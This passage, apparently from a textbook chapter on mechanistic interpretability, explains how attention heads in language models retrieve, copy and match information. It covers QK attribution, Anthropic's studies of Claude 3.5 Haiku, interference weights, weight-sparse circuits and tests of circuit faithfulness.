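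Other heads find and copy information in documents of tens of thousands of tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that it answers. They scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that the head attended to most as the model wrote those same tokens. In every model they examined, only about 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50 of these retrieval heads cut performance to below half in all the models, and the models often made up a fluent answer instead. Masking random heads did much less harm. Many retrieval heads may be induction heads working over longer distances. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that in a Llama model, heads found by a related method had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the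 rest. The set of heads that copy also changes as the model writes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1-8B met the copying criterion at an average step, but 238 met it at some point.

Much of the attention in a large model retrieves nothing. Elhage and colleagues had noticed heads attending to an uninformative token, and Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. The sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that it receives almost 80 percent of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. They argue that sinks prevent deep models from mixing information between tokens so much that the tokens become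 hard to tell apart. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends mostly to the first token, whose value vector is small, so the head changes almost nothing. Removing sink tokens can still severely harm a model's predictions. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first four tokens from a long text's stored keys and values, Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.4 to 5,158. When they used four line breaks instead, perplexity was 5.6, so the tokens' meaning hardly matters. For one simple task, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer model can make its error vanish only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever the task requires no action. The proof relies on the attention weights summing to one, and models trained without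 that constraint solved the task with no sink.

### Why an attention pattern is not an explanation

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not what it writes. For example, if a text connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and a question calls for the answer "Yuki", a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki". A score that rewards literal copying will miss this head. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) instead scored heads by how much their output from the relevant passage raised the correct answer's logit. On questions of this type, ablating the top 50 heads by this measure in Qwen3-8B reduced overlap with the correct answers from 0.40 to zero, while ablating the top 50 by the literal-copying score reduced it to 0.29.

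The pattern also doesn't show why the head looks there, because each score combines everything in the query and the key into one number. A head might give "Mary" a high score because it is a name, because it appeared early, because it has appeared only once, or for several such reasons together. Patching can separate these reasons if the researcher has already thought of them and can build pairs of sentences that differ in only one. It can also identify which earlier head supplied the deciding information. Splitting the score itself into parts is more direct.

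### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The method is called QK attribution. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, the trained dictionary of feature directions described earlier. Write the residual stream at the current token $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a z_a^{(i)} d_a + b + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $z_a^{(i)}$ is how strongly that feature is active at token $i$, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the dictionary misses. The stream $x_j$ at the earlier token has the same form. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the QK circuit, and leaving out the constant scaling, the score expands to

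$$
\begin{aligned}
x_i^\top M x_j \;=\;& \sum_{a,c} z_a^{(i)} z_c^{(j)} \, d_a^\top M d_c \\
&+ \sum_a z_a^{(i)} \, d_a^\top M b \;+\; \sum_c z_c^{(j)} \, b^\top M d_c \;+\; b^\top M b \\
&+ \varepsilon_i^\top M x_j \;+\; (x_i - \varepsilon_i)^\top M \varepsilon_j .
\end{aligned}
$$

Each term in the top line belongs to a pair of features, one at the current token (the query side) and one at the earlier token (the key side). The parameters fix the strength of their interaction, $d_a^\top M d_c$, and the prompt determines how active each feature is. In the middle line, a term such as $b^\top M d_c$ gives the head a tendency to attend to tokens with feature $c$, whatever the current token is. The bottom line contains the dictionary's errors. The terms add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can sort them by size and examine the largest.

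For example, suppose the current token has feature $a$ with strength 2 and feature $b'$ with strength 1, and the earlier token has feature $c$ with strength 3. If $a$ and $c$ interact with weight 0.5 and $b'$ and $c$ with weight −1, the pairs contribute 3 and −3 to the score. The total is zero, the same as if none of the tokens' features interacted, and only the list of pairs distinguishes the two cases.

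In a head that copies repeated tokens, the largest feature pair should be "the current token is X" on the query side and "the token after X" on the key side. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, compares this with a head that handles rhyme. When that head attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", the features involved included one for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line. This begins to show what a "fuzzy" induction head matches on.

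Even a coarse version of the expansion can be informative. GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector to every query. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) isolated the part of the score that comes from this bias. This part doesn't depend on the current token, so it changes an earlier token's score by the same amount whichever token is attending to it. It is unusually large for the first token because the first layer's MLP turns the vector for position one into a few very large numbers, and the bias acts most strongly on those entries. When the researchers set the bias to zero, average attention to the first token in layers with strong sinks fell from 0.56 to 0.25. Giving the first token the vector for position two lowered this attention to 0.02, while erasing the token's identity left it at 0.56. This explains fairly completely why these heads look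 where they do in GPT-2, but many other models have sinks without any query bias, so they must produce them in another way.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also applies the full expansion to the circuit for "Mary". It traces the important heads' scores to features from earlier layers and recovers much the same stages as Wang and colleagues did. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a head's feature interactions as symbolic rules, which could make a long list of interactions easier to use.

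### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, contains the most detailed use of QK attribution in a commercial model. The same group had previously drawn attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features active on a prompt and the connections show how much one feature contributes to another. Those graphs kept every attention pattern fixed, so they showed that information had moved between tokens but not why a head had attended to a particular token.

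Before explaining a head's attention, the researchers need to know which heads matter for a given connection. They train a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each connection spans one layer and passes through no chain of heads. (Over many layers, the number of possible chains grows exponentially.) A single head's share of the connection from feature $s$ at token $j$ to feature $t$ at token $i$ is then

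$$A_{ij}\; z_s^{(j)} z_t^{(i)} \; d_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s .$$

QK attribution is applied to the heads with the largest shares.

In the first case, the model is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The old graph had a strong connection from "Sally" to the output, which explained only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". In the new analysis, the heads responsible attended to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". Their scores came mostly from the interaction between a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names.

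To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with the largest shares, about 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in those heads' QK circuits only. This did not change what the heads would copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The intervention probably needed so many heads because others compensate. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

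The textbook induction head matches a token's identity, and this one also matches a category. The researchers saw both kinds of matching at once when they changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and stopped the text at the second "Mary". The feature for "Mary" interacted with the one for "token after 'Mary'", and the aunt-or-uncle features at both tokens interacted with each other. There was little interaction across the two pairs, so at least two independent matches added to the head's attention to "Sue". Kamath and colleagues warn that even this picture is greatly simplified.

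The second case is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. The heads that carry "B" to the answer generally attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added it to those of option A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. The feature therefore helps determine the choice, but this doesn't explain how 1945 came to be marked as correct. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appear to combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. The researchers could not trace the process further back because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

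In the third case, the model answers yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found that two sets of heads compare the colour word directly with "banana". They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In what they call concordance heads, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score and the pair of "red" and "banana" lowers it. In discordance heads the signs are reversed. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns features there into one for plausible properties of things, which leads to "yes". A discordance head's OV circuit produces a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "no".

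Based on this account, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the queries of these heads on the question about yellow. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "no". Scaling the output of a single such head could also reverse the answer. The concordance heads had to be scaled more to change "no" to "yes" than the discordance heads did to change "yes" to "no". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

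The same heads appear to check sums. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model compares the "5" in the sum with a feature at "23" that represents numbers five apart. Again, there was no clear sign that it first worked out the answer. Recognising a step of five is different from adding, and it remains unclear from the study which properties these heads can check. The study also includes evidence beyond individual prompts. The eigenvalues of the QK circuit tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, as expected if concordance heads respond to a match and discordance heads to a mismatch.

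### What the list of pairs leaves out

QK attribution explains one token's score, but the attention a head gives that token also depends on the scores of all the others. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token had a weight of 0.67. If the second token's score rises from 1 to 4, the first token's weight falls to about 0.12, even though its own score and the feature pairs behind it haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the pairs at each competing token, including pairs that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter, which they list as a limitation.

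The error terms are also a problem, because a large one means that something unidentified influenced the score, as happened with 1945. Training an autoencoder at every layer gave the researchers smaller reconstruction errors than the alternatives they tried, but it made attributions through the MLPs nonlinear, so those attributions may hold only for the prompt under study. In models with rotary position encoding, the interaction between two features also changes with the distance between their tokens. The researchers ignored position in the "Aunt Sally" example, though it would presumably matter in a text that mentioned two aunts.

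The interventions are good evidence that the named features affect the answers on these prompts. But each case starts with one prompt or a few close variants. Kamath and colleagues name heads for what they do on those prompts, and don't expect them to do only that on other prompts.

### Finding the parts of a score without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the dictionary. They choose a property and collect many pairs of queries and keys, some in which the property matches and some in which it doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

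$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right].$$

Anything queries and keys share for other reasons should cancel, leaving the part due to the property. Singular value decomposition breaks $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of importance. The number of pairs with substantial weight is the property's rank. If the rank is low, the head compares that property within a small subspace, and a researcher can examine or alter only that subspace.

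They first checked the method on single heads that they had trained to find one item among sixteen by matching two hidden properties. Because they had built the data, they knew the right answer. The method recovered the rank of both properties as long as the head had enough dimensions for the two together. They then exchanged the relevant part of two items' keys. With $P$ the projection onto the recovered subspace, the original item's key becomes

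$$\tilde{k} = k + P\,(k' - k),$$

where $k'$ is the key of the item that should now attract attention, and that item's key gets the reverse change. Exchanging both properties moved all the attention to the new item, while exchanging random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the head had too few dimensions, it packed the properties into overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

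In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues studied "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, $\Delta C$ had a rank of one. Exchanging keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from one category to another, for example from a fruit to an animal. This worked far better than exchanging keys within a random subspace, but it did not move all the attention, so these heads must also use something outside the five-dimensional subspace.

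They also studied how the model tracks which object is in which box. The model is told that the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z and so on, and is then asked about the jam. It can find the right box using the word "jam" or the fact that the jam came second. Each prompt had nine such pairs, and nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. These heads usually represented the order of mention in a subspace of two or three dimensions, out of 128, and the object's identity in a subspace of nine or ten. Exchanging either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, exchanging both moved most of it, and exchanging random subspaces had a negligible effect.

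Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can also divide it into a part due to order, a part due to the object's identity and a remainder. In their example, the remainder is visible at individual tokens. The division also shows the part due to order favouring the wrong box, a mistake that the final attention weights could easily have hidden. The result can depend on which subspace is removed first, because any overlap between the two counts towards that one.

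Kamath and colleagues could discover comparisons they had not expected, such as the one between a colour and "banana", but only where their dictionary had suitable features. Lee and colleagues need no dictionary and can measure how much of a score a given property accounts for, but they must choose the property beforehand. Someone who didn't suspect that a model tracks the order of mention would not have built the prompts that reveal it. Lee and colleagues note that even a method that found such subspaces without a chosen property might return several that all make a head attend to the same token, with no obvious way to tell what each one represents.

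## What a head does outside the task it was studied on

The experiments on "Aunt Sally" and the colour of a banana explain what certain heads do on a few prompts. How much this tells us about the same heads on other text depends on the scope of the explanation, and there are three to distinguish:

- One prompt: on this text, the head attends to "Sally" because these features match.
- A distribution of text: on text from a stated source, such as web pages, the head does a certain job in a stated share of cases.
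- Every possible input: whatever tokens the model reads, the head does this job, or never does some other thing.

If a head follows a rule on all 3,000 randomly drawn texts, we can be about 95 percent confident that it breaks the rule on fewer than one text in a thousand from the same source. That figure doesn't apply when someone chooses a text to make the head break the rule. We also can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens.

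### One head across a model's training text

Two heads in the GPT-2 small circuit for "Mary" lower the logits of the names they attend to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them on an open replica of the model's training text and found that it also does this to words other than names. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

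The weights support this account. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, a head that attends to a token puts that same token among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7 percent, the token that the model is about to predict gets a higher attention score than any other token would. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does apart from this job. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict next, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. With $D$ for the average distance from the intact model's predictions (measured as KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities), the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

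$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only this job kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Copy suppression accounts for about 77 percent of the head's effect, measured across a distribution of text. The other 23 percent is unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head acts in a given context.

Most heads are probably harder to sum up. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the ten most relevant features were all closely related for only 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate is rough, because a reader may miss a theme that the ten features share.

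### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for studying heads on ordinary text. For each head, the tool shows the passages where its attention is sharpest. It also plots the head's queries, keys and outputs to show whether they form separate groups, and runs QK attribution (the method that splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features) on any two tokens. The researchers used it on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with widely varying success.

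One rhyming head, which connects "gleam" with "dream", is an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens. Its OV circuit copies the token the head attends to, as in a literal induction head, so only the choice of where to attend is fuzzy. Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The usual induction score counts only exact repeats, so a researcher who relied on it would overlook this kind of matching.

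Earlier work at Anthropic had studied another head, in an early layer, that helps track the length of the current line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it also does two unrelated things. When the tokenizer splits a long word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the head often attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same for years, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and a three-digit token such as "776".

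The head's queries, keys and outputs formed three separate groups, one for each job, and few examples fell outside them. A stricter test, which nobody has done yet, would be to build a simpler head for each job and check that the three together reproduce the original. One head can do several jobs without making its output ambiguous to later layers, because it can write each result in a different direction of the residual stream. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

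### A pattern that stopped at 1986

The researchers tested the head's job with years by keeping a prompt fixed and changing only the year. The head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986, but not for later ones. The examples they had already examined suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. In each example, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, and the tokenizer splits all of those years in this way. The researchers don't explain the cut-off, and neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had given any sign of it.

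Each attribution correctly explained the score for one year, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the pattern held for untested years. Thirteen of the thousand years break the pattern, so someone who tested fifty at random would have had about an even chance of finding no exception. The exceptions, 1987 to 1999, are presumably among the years that ordinary text mentions most.

The sweep worked because there were only a thousand cases to try. It covered only one prompt, and the cut-off might be different in another. Most things we would like to know about a head involve too many cases to try them all.

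### A more general job, and a partly understood one

The third head is one of the heads that carry the answer "B" to the output when the model answers a multiple-choice question. The passages on which it attends most sharply include a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case Luger and colleagues examined, the key carried a feature marking some content as relevant, the query carried a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied the information at the attended position.

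The head could be doing one job in these examples or several that happen to look alike, since each example involves different features. To find out, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that the weights map close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, such as those in the examples above. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key weights map them to similar directions. When the researchers ran the same test on a year feature in the head with three jobs, the nearby features were all about years.

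The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head does one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description of the job precise enough to test on every passage. If "relevant content" can mean whatever the head attends to, no example could count against their guess.

The fourth head attends mostly between places, and sometimes between people and teams. In one passage it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. The researchers suspected that the head tends not to attend between things that belong together, and wrote sentences to test this. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

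They then generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, although one is not. In 98 percent of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's query and key weights explain this preference. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. (This measure is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.) After the head applies its query and key weights, the average similarity is −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and foreign cities.

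Still, this didn't make the head's behaviour on ordinary text easy to understand. Some of the passages aren't about places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. One puzzling case did fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian organisation. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, it usually stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

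Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what this head does with places. The 98 percent figure comes from sentences they wrote to bring out the effect, and it doesn't measure what share of the head's ordinary activity the effect explains. McDougall and colleagues measured that share for copy suppression, but there is no such figure for any of the four heads in Claude.

### Reading the weights, and what gets in the way

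All of these accounts depend on examples that researchers found or wrote. The weights are the same on every input, so if we could read a head's behaviour from them, we wouldn't have to worry about examples we had missed. For this, researchers use virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature acts on another through the residual stream. If feature $a$ writes along direction $d_a$ and feature $b$ reads along direction $r_b$, the virtual weight between them is $r_b \cdot d_a$ on any prompt.

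Features share the residual stream's dimensions, so even unrelated features have nonzero virtual weights between them, called interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these weights in small networks trained to compress many features into few dimensions and then recover them.

The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. Suppose the network has to pass each feature through unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. In two dimensions, a good solution is to point the three features 120 degrees apart, which gives the weights

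$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

followed by a step that sets negative numbers to zero. If only the first feature is active, the network computes $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and then outputs $(1, 0, 0)$, which is exactly right. If the first two are active together, it computes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$ and outputs both at half strength. The entries of $-\tfrac12$ are interference. If those two features never occur together in training, the error never appears and training has no reason to correct it.

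In the note's first experiment, Olah and colleagues trained two networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The intended weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. A second setup, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, was closer to what the group had seen in language models. Its intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights was not enough to separate them.

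### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, trained on real text and code. They replaced its MLP with a dictionary of 4,096 features plus an error term, then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million weights, over a hundred times the model's parameter count.

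The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the logits raises "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this connection. If we tried to explain each of the largest weights, we would waste effort on a connection with no function.

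To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues use two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contribution to each logit, and the variance is taken over the model's output probabilities $p$. If a weight contributes to only one token's logit, the variance is $a^2 p(1-p)$, which is tiny when that token is very unlikely to come next. For example, if "E" has a probability of 0.3 and a weight adds 1 to its logit, the contribution to effectiveness is $\tfrac12 \times 0.21$, or about 0.1. If another weight adds 2 to the logit of "utions", which has a probability of one in a million, the contribution is only about 0.000002.

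Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for weights that make the model's predictions worse. It is the more direct measure, but for most kinds of weight it takes a lot of computation, even in a model this small.

By these measures, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". But size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were also among the most helpful. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

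Removing the 70 percent of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million of the original 331 million weights, in a model with one layer. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues therefore doubt that a better filter would leave a model small enough to read, and think researchers will need to find a better set of features. They also say that these measures don't scale well to frontier models.

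### Why an unused connection can still matter

Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over training text. If two features never occur together in that text, the connection between them scores close to zero, however large it is. But the connection is still in the model, and it will take effect if an input activates both features. In the worked example above, suppose an unusual prompt raised the probability of "utions" after "IN" from one in a million to one in ten. The same weight would then have about 90,000 times as much effect on the prediction.

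A filtered model therefore can't substitute for the original when a claim covers every input. A copy without 70 percent of its virtual weights predicts ordinary text almost as well as the original, but it computes a different function. Even if we proved that the copy never produces some output, the full model might still produce it on a text that uses the deleted connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic group had already found that many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

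Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Neither they nor Turner and colleagues construct such an input, so the link remains unproven. Olah and colleagues also think that alignment research can probably ignore these weights, because they are noise that training didn't select for, though they say this "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they aren't fully convinced. Even if they are right about alignment, the argument doesn't apply to security, because an attacker can exploit an input that works through noise as well as one that works through a learned function.

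### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to train models with fewer connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that write Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and, for each, deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

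One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two types. A later head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Some parts of the circuit, but not all, have the same meaning across the training text as they have on the task.

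Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, for a list inside a list, two. One head attends about equally to all tokens so far, so it computes the average of an "open bracket" signal. With $b$ open brackets among $n$ tokens, that average is roughly $b/n$. If the average exceeds a threshold, a later head raises the logit of the double bracket.

Understanding this circuit suggests two ways to break it. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A long list should lower the average, since two brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model failed as predicted. The second failure also occurred in the full model, before they had deleted anything. This explanation is better than one that only fits the examples behind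 it, because it correctly predicted behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism. But showing that a model can't fail is harder than finding an input that makes it fail, because it requires ruling out every other route to the wrong answer.

Even in a sparse model, a readable circuit may not work the way the model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then extracted circuits for choosing "him" or "her" in sentences where the second person named urges the first. These sentences always paired a man with a woman. When both people had the same gender, many of the circuits chose the wrong pronoun almost every time, although the full model gave the right one an average probability of 81 percent. A circuit can do well on the mixed-gender sentences by choosing the opposite of the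 second person's gender, but the full model must have been doing something else.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do not start from a chosen task. They remove a single weight, record where the model's predictions change most across a large body of text, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply must undo at most 25 percent. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens and hold up on ten new samples of text.

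Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model are interpretable by this standard, as are 9.6 percent in Drori's. The figure is 1.5 percent for an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4 percent for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. These may be underestimates, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings. But the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and the researchers tested them only on text similar to the training text.

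Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect them ever to match frontier models. They have also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

To partly get around this, they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learn maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest training a sparse model this way for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Such a model would take less compute to train, but the explanation would again cover only the texts collected for it.

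### Splitting up the parameters of an ordinary model

The research company Goodfire has tried to find simple parts in a model that nobody trained to be readable. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $g_c$ for this importance, and $U_c$ and $V_c$ for the directions that piece $c$ writes and reads, the model should give nearly the same predictions with any weights of the form

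$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0 can be removed wholly or partly, in any combination with others. Training tries random combinations, and also combinations that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible. Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would not be a sufficient test, because two pieces with large and opposite effects would cancel out and pass.

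In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 are needed to process an average token. In the attention layers, the pieces usually extend over several heads. For example, one query piece and one key piece together make many heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. The head that attends most to the previous token puts only around 60 percent of its attention there, and part of the rest comes from a different pair of pieces, which directs attention to punctuation and line breaks.

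If a head contains parts of several jobs, and each job may involve several heads, then a head is sometimes the wrong unit to explain. Luger and colleagues suspected that some jobs are spread over heads but knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. They wanted an example that makes little sense when you look at any single head. Attention to the previous token may not qualify, because one head shows it clearly.

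The decomposition also shows how easily a small explanation can mislead. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces of the model are enough to reproduce this prediction, and they raise the probability to 0.895. One route carries the information that a princess is female, and the other reflects the fact that a pronoun often follows "lost". But when an optimiser chose how much of every other piece to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her", but they don't suppress all the other parts of the model that promote something else. The researchers also built a version to withstand such removals. It needed 150 pieces, not all of which they claim to understand, and the probability could still fall to 0.443.

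The model also predicts less accurately when it uses only the pieces with an importance above zero. Its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The predictions change much more when an optimiser searches for harmful removals. Their KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The researchers note that complete robustness might not be desirable, since a strong enough optimiser could exploit random noise. The optimiser also chose only which parts of the model to remove, while the text stayed ordinary. The experiments therefore don't test whether a piece that is unimportant on ordinary text stays unimportant when an attacker leaves the model intact and chooses the text.

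## When an account of a circuit is faithful, complete and unique

In Goodfire's four-layer model, six pieces were enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost", but they were no longer enough when an optimiser chose how much of every other piece to remove. A circuit can reproduce a prediction and still be a poor account of how the model arrives at it. Wang and colleagues knew of this problem when they traced how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", so they tested their circuit of 26 heads for what they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

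### Three tests and what the circuit scored

To run the circuit alone, the researchers kept its heads active only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. These make up 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a position. They replaced all other head outputs with their averages over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. These averages still carry the grammar of the sentence, but no information about which name is repeated. $M$ denotes the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference between the correct and the repeated name.

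The circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The model's average is 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, which means the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance.

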